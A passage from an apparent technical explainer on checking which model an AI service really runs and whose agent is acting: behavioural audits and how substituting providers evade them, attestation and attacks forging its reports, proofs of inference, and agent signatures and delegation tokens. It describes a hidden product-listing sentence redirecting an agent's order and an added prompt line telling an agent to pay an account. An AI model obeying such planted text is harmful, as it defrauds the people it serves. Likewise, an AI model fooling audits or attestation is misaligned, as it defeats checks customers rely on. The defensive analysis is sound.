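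The training did not make the cheap models more capable. The trained Gemma solved 9 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 50 per cent for the model it imitated. The owner of the import business might therefore catch an imitator by giving it a complicated old invoice whose total she already knows. The study tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the attack would work for today's leading models.

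### Why a short list of questions is easy to learn

Zhang, Li and Wang also explain mathematically why the attack can work. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. A table's rank is roughly the number of independent input patterns it can respond to. A small model's tables have lower ranks than a large model's, and the extra weights can add only a limited number of patterns.

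Suppose a table in the expensive model has rank 100, the matching table in the cheap model has rank 60, and the extra weights can add at most 16. The cheap model's table then has a rank of at most 76, so its results must differ from the expensive model's for some inputs.

But a test covers only a small part of what a model can do. If most of its questions are variations on "Which model is this?", their inputs contain few independent patterns, and the extra weights may be enough to handle them. A simple classifier makes imitation even easier, because the cheap model has to match only the features the classifier uses. The proofs cover individual tables rather than complete answers, so they can't show how often an imitator will pass.

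Security questions have the same weakness. A fraudster who knows that a bank asks for a customer's city of birth and first pet only needs to learn those two answers. The caller could not prepare this way for the Ferrari executive's question about a recommended book.

### Harder tests

Researchers published several tests in 2026 that are more difficult to prepare for:

| Test | Size of one audit | Cost of one audit | Evasions the researchers tried |
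|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh factual questions (Fang and colleagues) | 105 to 681 questions for the original 16 models | Up to $0.67 | Misleading prompts, partial substitution |
| Choice of tools (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 requests | Under $1 | Misleading prompts, imitation training, partial substitution |
| Unusual replies (Mei and colleagues) | 200 requests | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | Partial substitution |

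Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numbers at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones keep changing. Some facts in between get the same answer each time from one model, often a wrong one, and different answers from other models. The tester uses the official model to generate such facts, then asks it about each one again under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers. A service fails if its answers differ from these clearly more often than the official model's own answers do.

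This method caught all 155 commercially sensible substitutions among 16 models and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. Writing 3,696 questions for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total, so a tester can afford to keep the questions secret and replace them often.

A provider that substitutes another model on only some requests can still escape detection. Two rounds of questions caught this 95 per cent of the time only when the provider answered at least 15 to 34 per cent of requests with a budget model, or 22 to 55 per cent with a model of the same class. Fang and colleagues also don't promise security against a provider that can recognise every question.

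Wang and colleagues' test suits agents because it measures which tools a model picks. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to add a meeting to a calendar, and count how often it picks each one. Using 20 such situations, each repeated 50 times, they told apart all 630 pairs of 36 models. Adding a system prompt to the right model caused a false alarm in one of 15 cases, far fewer than with Model Equality Testing.

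They then tried to beat their own test. Showing examples of GPT-5.4's choices to GPT-5.4 mini didn't work. Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the choices of Qwen2.5 7B, passed the test on the 48 situations used in training but failed on 12 new ones. This is good evidence for using fresh questions, although it comes from just one pair of small models. A provider that used the real GPT-5.4 for 40 per cent of requests and GPT-5.4 mini for the rest also passed the test.

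Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL specifically for partial substitution. They send ordinary chat, coding and maths requests, which give a provider less to recognise, and use the genuine model's weights to measure how surprising each reply is. The surprise of one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the genuine model gives it. Adding this up over the whole reply gives its total surprise, and the score is

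z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If a reply has a total surprise of 80, and the expected total for the genuine model is 50 with a standard deviation of 9, the reply's z-score is about 3.3. The test counts replies with a z-score above 3.

An honest provider's settings can make all its replies a little more or less surprising, so Mei and colleagues adjust the temperature in the calculation until the scores average about zero before counting high scores. A few replies from another model will still stand out. The test raises an alarm when the number of replies scoring above 3, out of 200, exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

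They tried 16 combinations of substitute and settings. In the median case, the test caught 5 per cent substitution 55 per cent of the time, 10 per cent substitution 99 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent substitution almost always. The exception was an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform. When its replies were long, the test caught it at most 7 per cent of the time. The same model was much easier to catch on another company's platform, and it isn't clear why.

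API-TAIL can't check closed models because the tester needs the weights. Mei and colleagues mixed the replies at random and did not try a substitute trained to imitate the genuine model. Such training could make the substitute's replies less surprising and so harder to catch.

A provider may also recognise the tester rather than the questions. A new account that sends 200 unrelated requests in an hour looks like an audit, so the provider can give that account the genuine model. The owner of the import business can make this less likely by sending a few test questions at a time from her agent's normal account, among its ordinary work.

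Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest including the test in a real request by telling the model to start its answer with a few random digits. The provider then can't send the test to the genuine model and the work to a cheap one just by sorting requests. But if it notices the instruction, it could have the genuine model write the digits and the cheap model write the rest.

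## What can a signed attestation prove about the model that is running?

In attestation, the customer gets a statement about the software and weights on the server, signed by the server's processor with a key that the provider isn't supposed to be able to reach. Attestation relies on a hash of the weights because a provider can train a cheap model to pass a behavioural test, but can't give its weights the same hash as the expensive model's.

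A signed attestation comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation and can sign a report of what it loaded. The environment encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operator doesn't have. Intel's version for servers is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that perform most of a language model's computation, have a similar mode.

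### From the server to the phone

Suppose the import business's agent uses a model whose weights anyone can download, and the provider offers attestation. A careful exchange would go like this:

1. The provider publishes its server code, the hash of the weights and the measurement that they should produce together.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes whatever it loads next, and so on up to the weights.
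3. The protected environment creates a new key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside.
4. The owner's app sends a nonce.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the nonce and the connection's public key.
6. The app checks the signature using the chip maker's public key, compares the measurement with the published one, and checks the nonce and the connection key. If everything matches, it sets up the encrypted connection with that key.

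The measurement is a single value that summarises everything the server loaded. The processor starts from a fixed value m₀ and updates it for each item:

m₁ = H(m₀, H(code))
m₂ = H(m₁, H(weights))

H is the hash function. Software can add items but can't set the value directly, so a server that has loaded the wrong weights can't get back to the published m₂. The report is then

s = Sign(chip key, m₂, H(nonce, K))

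where K is the public key for the connection.

The processor measures only the first program. If that program recorded one file's hash and then loaded another, the measurement would look right but wouldn't show which file was loaded. Outsiders therefore need to be able to read the program's code, build it themselves, and get the same measurement.

Attesting a language model also requires a report from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines Intel's report with one from Nvidia. The link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, and the GPU releases the keys only after attestation passes.

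The owner sees none of this. Her app does the checking, so a copycat app could show her a green tick without checking anything.

### Tying the report to the connection

If the report contained only the measurement and the nonce, a relay attack would defeat it. A dishonest provider could run the promised model on one server and a cheaper model on many others. When the owner's app connected to one of the cheaper model's servers and sent its nonce, that server would pass the nonce to the server running the promised model and return the signed report. The report would be genuine and fresh, but the cheaper model would answer her questions.

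Including K in the report is meant to prevent this. The app will only use the key in the report, and the cheap server doesn't have the matching private key.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the web's usual encrypted connections. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation report to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

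One problem is that the attestation report identifies the software but not the machine. Two servers with the same code and weights have the same measurement, even if one is in a guarded data centre and an attacker has compromised the other. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

### What services offer, and how much it slows them down

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software for each release and records its hash in a public log, where it can add entries but not change old ones. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Researchers can inspect the software and run it on a Mac.

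The log prevents Apple from quietly giving one customer different software, because the customer's device would reject any release missing from the log. But Apple makes the chips, the software and the log, so the customer still relies on Apple's keys and hardware.

Other providers can build something similar from chips that anyone can buy. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without the protection. With one request at a time, the protected server produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117, about 15 per cent fewer. With 64 requests at once, as on a busy service, the loss was under 3 per cent. The first word of a reply took 79 milliseconds to arrive from the protected server, compared with 68 without protection.

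Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found similar results on newer chips. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four Nvidia B200s and about 3 per cent slower on eight. The slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent when the software was poorly configured.

The difference comes mostly from communication, because the GPU calculates about as fast as before. Each command to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of a reply, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded all the commands and sent them as one bundle, each step was only 4 per cent slower. These tests exclude the time attestation takes and any delay when the server starts.

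### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the server loaded particular files, but someone still has to identify them. If the weights are open, anyone can download them from the developer and calculate the hash. If the provider has compressed the weights, the hash will differ, so the provider should publish its compression method for others to repeat.

Customers can't check a closed model this way, because if a provider publishes a hash and says it is Claude's, they have no file to compare it with. The developer could sign a statement that a certain model and version has that hash. This would be good evidence even when a reseller runs the model, since the reseller can't forge the developer's signature. This arrangement could also suit the developer, because the protected environment is designed to stop the reseller from copying the weights.

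When the developer is also the provider, its signature adds little to what it already advertises about the model. A published hash would still make it harder for the developer to swap models without telling anyone. Customers who want more assurance need an outside auditor to examine the weights at the developer's offices, test them, and sign a statement that links the results to the hash, and they would then have to trust the auditor.

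The system prompt is a separate problem. If the provider's code accepts a prompt after the server starts, the measurement covers the code but not the prompt. Someone could add a line telling the agent to pay a certain account, and the report would be exactly the same. The server could instead measure the prompt like any other file:

m₃ = H(m₂, H(system prompt))

Now the extra line changes the measurement, but this helps the owner only if she, or someone she trusts, has read the approved prompt. If an app writes a new prompt for each customer, one published measurement won't fit everyone, but the app could include the prompt's hash in each signed reply. The agent's memory and the emails it reads can also redirect it, and they change too often to publish.

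The code might also send some requests to a cheaper model on another server. Only someone who had read the code could tell this from the measurement. Cai and colleagues therefore argue that attestation needs an open-source serving system and a way to distribute and check model hashes.

An attestation report describes what the server loaded, so it may not reveal that an attacker has since taken control through a bug. It also can't show that the model behaves well, because a hash doesn't reveal hidden flaws, and even the right model can still act on a forged invoice.

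### How attackers have forged reports

All of this depends on the processor signing only true reports, but researchers have repeatedly made processors sign false ones or signed false ones themselves with keys stolen from processors.

Two attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, placed a small device between the processor and memory of servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did the same on servers with the newer DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand.

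Researchers extracted a secret key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report they liked for unprotected software on any machine. In another relay attack, they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. A language-model service running without protection then passed Nvidia's attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper and smaller version of the equipment. The parts cost $159, and someone can install the device in minutes during one visit. The attacker also needs control of the server's main software, but can do everything else remotely.

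Their attack works because the processor encrypts its memory but can't check whether the contents are current, a weakness similar to a missing nonce. The device blocks some updates to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to give a malicious program the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's system then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

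*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD servers that needs no device attached to the memory, only software and hardware such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control the program that manages the server's virtual machines and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. The researchers copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious program, so the malicious program's reports described the harmless one. In another test, they read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts.

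The chip makers have responded differently to the two kinds of attack. AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the full update in December. Customers then have to get it from their server's maker. Intel and AMD consider TEE.fail, which attacks through the memory, out of scope because it requires physical access, and SC Media reports that neither plans to release a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

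The makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and wants protection from hackers. It is much less reassuring for a customer who wants to check the provider, because a provider that owns its servers has all the access these attacks need. The provider may also have a financial motive. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $24.90 more per million tokens than a small Qwen model. A provider that saved that difference by substituting the Qwen model would recover the price of the parts for DDRop after about 6.4 million tokens.

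Cai and colleagues say that trusted execution environments can provably guarantee a model's integrity. That guarantee holds only while the keys stay secret and the processor measures accurately. Attestation is therefore better evidence when the provider rents its servers from a company with no interest in helping it cheat.

Accepting a report from any genuine chip is also risky, because an attacker who extracts the key from one server at home can sign reports for all the others. Some services now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. A list of accepted processors could also help protect against attackers diverting connections to another machine, although SC Media doesn't say whether anyone has tested this.

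### Checks that don't depend on the chip

A developer can sign the model file, or a provider can sign each reply. Someone else can recompute a sample of the replies. The provider can also attach a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, which doesn't reveal the secret numbers it used. The table compares what the customer has to trust in each case:

| Method | What the customer must trust | Cost |
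|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the people with access to the server, and the published code | 1 to 3% of speed when well configured |
| Signed model file | The signer, and whoever loads the file | One hash and one signature check |
| Signed replies | The signer's word about which model it used | Almost nothing |
| Recomputing a sample | The checker, who needs the weights and the customer's messages | Repeating part of the work |
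| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 40 to 95 times the original computation |

With closed weights, every one of these methods also needs somebody to vouch that the weights belong to the advertised model.

### Signing files and replies

A signed model file protects people who run a model themselves, because they can calculate the file's hash and check the developer's signature on it. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds to hash it. An old version with a known flaw also passes this check, so users need to know which version is current.

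A customer of an online service never sees the model file that the server runs. The provider can show her a correctly signed file and run a different one, so the signature is useful to her only if something else, such as attestation, shows that the server loaded the signed file.

Signing each reply takes little computation and proves which provider answered, but not which model it ran. If the provider signs "Claude produced this reply", it is only repeating its own claim. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses such receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

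When a customer gets a cheaper model than the one she paid for, the cheat is often a reseller. If the model's developer signed every reply, a reseller that used a cheaper model couldn't produce the signature. The signed text should include the customer's request, a nonce, the reply and the name of the model. Otherwise the reseller could reuse an old reply or secretly add instructions to the request. The customer would still have to trust what the developer says about its own models, but she would have a record to use against it if she later learned it had lied.

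### Recomputing a sample of replies

An auditor who has the weights can run a request again and compare the results. The auditor can choose which replies to check after the provider has sent them, so the provider can't recognise a test and switch to the right model for it. If the provider uses a different model for 5 per cent of replies, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of those replies 99.4 per cent of the time.

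The auditor can't just check for identical text, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens on the user's own hardware too. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by comparing numbers the model computes internally. With each reply, the provider sends a fingerprint of those numbers, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor then checks whether its own numbers are close enough. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. These results don't mean the error rate is zero against a provider who designs a substitute to beat the method.

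DiFR, also from 2025, gives the auditor's model the random numbers that the provider used to choose each token. The auditor's model should then choose nearly the same tokens, with most differences occurring where two tokens were almost tied. In its developers' tests, DiFR separated a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. A version that also compares the model's internal numbers needed only two tokens.

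These error rates are far lower than those of tests that use only the text. But as Song points out, the checker needs the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random numbers, and a customer of a closed model never has all three. The methods are therefore suited to open models, or to developers that want to check their resellers. To use them, the owner of the import business would also have to let the auditor read her agent's emails.

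### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust either the chip maker or the auditor. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, as protection against routing services that secretly substitute a model and attackers who alter its output.

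It may seem strange that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C. The checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r

If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always match. If one entry of C is wrong, they match only when one particular number in r is zero. With p possible values for each number, the chance of that is 1/p. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, multiplying A and B the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million.

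Real proof systems use more complicated checks that don't require the customer to have the tables. The provider must commit to all its numbers before it learns the random numbers used in the checks, or it could choose wrong numbers that pass the checks. It can't wait for each customer to send random numbers, so it calculates them from a hash of its commitment.

Proofs have become much faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a single processor core. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a model four times as large in 92.5 seconds, although on a powerful GPU. Solberg also compares Sable with FlashProve:

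| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token |
| Speed on one GPU | About 44 tokens per second | About 111 tokens per second |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| What a proof checks | The whole reply | By default, one token |
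| Keeps weights secret | No | Yes |

Proving a reply still takes much more computation than generating it. Solberg puts the proving work at 41 to 50 times the original computation, and its cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Checking a proof is easier than producing one. A single processor core can check Sable's 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds.

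What a proof checks can matter more than its speed. A FlashProve proof doesn't detect when someone has cut a reply short. If the agent wrote "Pay the supplier, but call first to confirm the account", someone could remove everything after "supplier" and the proof would still pass. Sable proves where the reply stops, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

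Both systems also change the model they prove, replacing the usual GPU arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the ordinary one at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of their ordinary versions on general knowledge and school maths, so a different token often does no harm. But the customer has to accept the converted model, because a proof about that model cannot verify a reply from the ordinary one.

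Song proposes leaving the ordinary model alone and proving only random samples of its calculation, with some allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It has to be that small because a provider could keep generating proofs in private until one happened to miss the bad parts. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

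At Song's default setting for σ, a provider can get just under half of the work wrong and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work requires 6.6 times as many samples. The prototype is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

Each proof costs 6.4 cents, so the owner of the import business could afford one for every large payment. Proofs for 200 daily emails would cost almost $13 a day. If her agent paid a forged invoice, the proof would show that the model she chose had processed the invoice and output the decision to pay it.

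## How can a website or another agent check whose agent has arrived?

An online marketplace that receives an order in the import business's name can't see the owner's phone, and proof of which model ran wouldn't show who sent the order. The owner may have sent it from her browser. Her agent may have sent it, either declaring itself or logging in with her password without revealing that it was software. Or an attacker may have sent it while claiming to be a well-known agent.

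Many sites identify visiting software by its user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself. Anyone can put any name there. The security firm DataDome warned in early 2026 that sites that admit known AI agents based on this string also admit anyone who copies it, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges*.

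### Impostors posing as agents, and agents posing as people

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that a marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent over one week in October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords, at an average of about 41 visits a minute. The attack was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent traffic counted across five industries that week.

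The figures come from Cequence, a company that sells software for detecting such traffic. Pogorelec names neither the marketplace nor the agent, so outsiders can't check the count. But the activity during the visits is good evidence that they were fake, because an agent with real customers would sometimes look at a product or log in successfully.

Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker who posed as 32 AI bots. The attacker used the names of OpenAI's and Claude's web crawlers, among others, while searching sites for exposed passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*).

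Genuine agents can be just as hard to identify. In September, a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic appeared at a telecom company. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, passed the second login check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. It identified itself to the company's site as a normal browser on a desktop computer.

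The traffic stood out when a new version of that browser was released. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98 per cent of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its machines at once. The company let the traffic continue under monitoring because it seemed harmless. That was reasonable, but it relied on a lucky clue that did not show whether any particular customer had sent the agent.

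Most agent visits involve little risk. In a sample of 281,627 visits from mid-October, 85 per cent only read pages or compared products, while about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports a similar pattern in another security firm's data, where most requests went to product and search pages. A site can therefore save its strictest identity checks for a small share of visits.

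### Signing a web request

A digital signature is much harder to copy than a name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe how agents could sign their web requests. Their scheme, Web Bot Auth, builds on the existing HTTP Message Signatures standard.

The company that runs the agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website. The agent adds three lines to each request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the web address where the site can find the public key. In simplified form, the signature is

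s = Sign(private key, [site, key address, time signed, expiry, key ID])

The key ID is a hash of the public key. The marketplace fetches the list of keys from the address, finds the one with that ID and uses it to check the signature. The two sides need no earlier contact, and the marketplace can save the keys for later visits.

The marketplace must also remember which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on his own website and wait for the marketplace to save it. He could then sign a request with that key but give Meta's address. If the marketplace looked up keys only by their ID, it would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and credit the request to Meta. Meta couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the marketplace would never fetch them.

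A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request, but not that the person or company behind the address is honest. A fraudster can register a convincing domain name, publish a key there and sign everything correctly, so the marketplace still has to decide which addresses to trust. The signature also doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent or the model it runs on, which the company can replace without changing its key.

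The simplest permitted signature covers the site but not the page or the contents of the request. Someone who copied it from a request to view a product could attach it to an order on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves a thief plenty of time to reuse the signature. Encryption hides web requests from most outsiders, but many sites filter their traffic through another company's servers, which can read the signatures.

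An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a hash of the contents. For an order, the contents usually include the items and the delivery address. Meunier and Major don't require the hash, because most automated requests only fetch pages and calculating it would slow down large uploads. Before accepting an order, a marketplace should ask for a signature that covers the page address, the hash and a nonce.

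The scheme has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The agent's operator can remove the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire. In one of the draft's examples, a saved copy lasts a day, so a thief could keep using the key to sign requests for almost 24 hours after the operator removed it.

According to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI already uses the scheme to sign requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with it, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check the signatures for the sites they serve.

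Most agents still don't prove who they are. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, that 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions between July and September included no verified identity. If the sites in that sample had required one, they would have turned away nearly all legitimate agent sessions. The lack of a verified identity is therefore almost no evidence of fraud.

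### Naming both the owner and her agent

When an agent logs in with its owner's password, the site's records show only the owner. If the agent makes a mistake, nobody can tell from those records whether the owner or the agent made it. South argues that agents should instead prove that they are acting for someone while remaining identifiable as separate from that person.

A delegation credential makes this possible. It is a signed record that a named principal has allowed a named agent to do certain things for a certain time. The usual way to create one is with OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. In a procedure called token exchange, the agent's software presents evidence of the owner's permission and of its own identity to an authorisation server. The server replies with a token, a short signed file that could contain the following:

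| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The owner of the import business |
| Actor | Her purchasing agent |
| Audience | One marketplace |
| Permission | Buy shipping boxes for up to €300 |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |

The "actor" field lets the marketplace distinguish the agent from the owner, which a shared password would not. The marketplace can then refuse the agent something it would allow the owner, such as changing the account's password.

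The purchasing agent might pass part of the job to another agent that books deliveries. Each credential in such a chain should allow the same actions as the one before it or fewer:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

P₀ is what the owner allowed, P₁ is what her agent may pass on, and P₂ is what the delivery agent may pass on in turn. If the owner allowed her agent only to buy boxes, no later agent can gain the right to read her email.

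Capping each credential at the owner's limit doesn't cap total spending. If the owner's limit is €300 and the purchasing agent gives three helpers credentials for €300 each, every credential is within the limit, but together the helpers could spend €900. Some program has to keep a running total, or the agent has to divide the €300 among them.

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when one person delegates to one agent but doesn't cover longer chains of delegation. They know of no standard in use for verifying a whole chain. A marketplace that receives an order from the third agent in a chain may therefore have to trust the second agent's word about what the owner allowed.

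The owner may also want to withdraw her permission before it expires. A marketplace can check a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server, but then it won't learn that she has withdrawn it. Checking each order with the server solves this, but purchases then stop whenever the server is down. A compromise is to issue tokens that last five minutes and renew them while the job continues, so that a withdrawal takes effect within five minutes.

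### One purchase, from permission to receipt

No single standard covers a whole purchase, but the existing parts could fit together. Here the owner wants 500 shipping boxes:

| Stage | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | On her phone, the owner approves up to €300 for boxes from one marketplace, delivered to her warehouse by Friday | She agreed to these limits |
| Credential | The authorisation server issues a token that names her and her agent | Which agent may use the permission |
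| Shopping | The agent compares boxes and signs its requests | Which company runs the agent |
| Order | The agent orders boxes for €282 and signs the order together with the token | This agent placed exactly this order |
| Check | The marketplace checks the signatures, limits and expiry, and whether the agent has already used the permission | The order was within the limits |
| Payment | The bank asks the owner to approve the amount and the payee, if its rules require this | She approved €282 to the marketplace |
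| Receipt | The marketplace signs the items, total, delivery address and token number | The marketplace accepted the order under her permission |

The agent signs the order and the token together so that a thief who copies the token can't spend the money. This works only if the agent has its own key. If every customer's agent signed with the same company key, the marketplace couldn't tell the owner's agent from a stranger's agent that had obtained her token.

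The receipt lets the owner's software compare what the agent bought with what she allowed. If the agent ordered 500 boxes and 5,000 arrive, she can show that the order was for 500. If the agent ordered 5,000, the records show who did what but don't determine who pays. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its principal allowed.

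### When two agents meet

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, which sends invoices and answers questions about them. The two agents could communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol in which an agent publishes a description of itself and what it can do. The supplier can sign its agent's description so that the import business's agent can check that nobody has altered it.

Descriptions are public, so a fraudster could send the supplier's genuine signed description from his own computer. The import business's agent should therefore either get the description from the supplier's known website and connect to the address in that description, or ask the other agent to sign a fresh nonce.

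An agent's operator can also sign a false description of what the agent does. According to Otsuka and colleagues, A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. A correctly signed description from the supplier is therefore no reason to let its agent change the bank account on file.

Some credentials let a server recognise a program that comes back, but not find out whose program it is. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, has used a form of registration in which a server gives credentials to any program that asks. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

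Many organisations couldn't identify their own agents precisely either. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent had them use shared keys. If five agents share a key and one of them leaks a customer file, the organisation can't tell from the key which agent did it.

### A valid credential in a hijacked agent

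A seller could use a sentence hidden in a product listing to tell visiting agents to send their orders to a different address. If an agent obeyed, it would sign the altered order with its real key and attach its real token. The signature would still be valid, because the seller would have changed the agent's instructions, not its identity.

More detailed credentials don't remove this problem. SPIFFE, which many companies use to identify their running software, can show which program is running on which machine, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

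A narrow permission can still limit the damage. In the purchase above, the marketplace would reject the altered order because the owner allowed delivery only to her warehouse. If she had left out the address, she could have lost up to €300. With her password instead of a token, the agent could have spent whatever her account allowed.

Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by what they do and to add checks before payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. Pogorelec reports that this kind of monitoring blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that conventional bot detection would have missed about 82 per cent of that traffic. Monitoring is better at exposing mass attacks than a single hijacked agent, because millions of failed logins are easier to notice than one order for boxes to an unusual address.

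### Standards in late 2026

Sites and agent developers can already use some of these methods, but the standards for combining them are unfinished. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. A draft has more standing once an IETF working group adopts it, but it may still change or never become a standard.

| Work | Status | What it covers |
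|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | Published IETF standard | Signing web requests in general |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 | Signed requests from agents and other bots |
| Registry for Web Bot Auth | Individual proposal | Lists of agents' key addresses |
| AIMS | Individual proposal, with security sections unfinished in April 2026 | A complete design for agent identity |
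| Bu's draft on agent protocols | Individual proposal | Keeping claims about identity and authority separate |
| OAuth 2.0 | Published IETF standard | Permission from one person to one agent |

Large companies support Web Bot Auth, but it is behind schedule. Its working group was due to send its standards for approval by 30 April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*. In September, Meunier and Major's text was still the working group's first draft, which had replaced an individual proposal.

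NIST's work on agents was at an earlier stage in the spring. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper had five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them. NIST's AI centre had started a separate initiative on agent standards in February.

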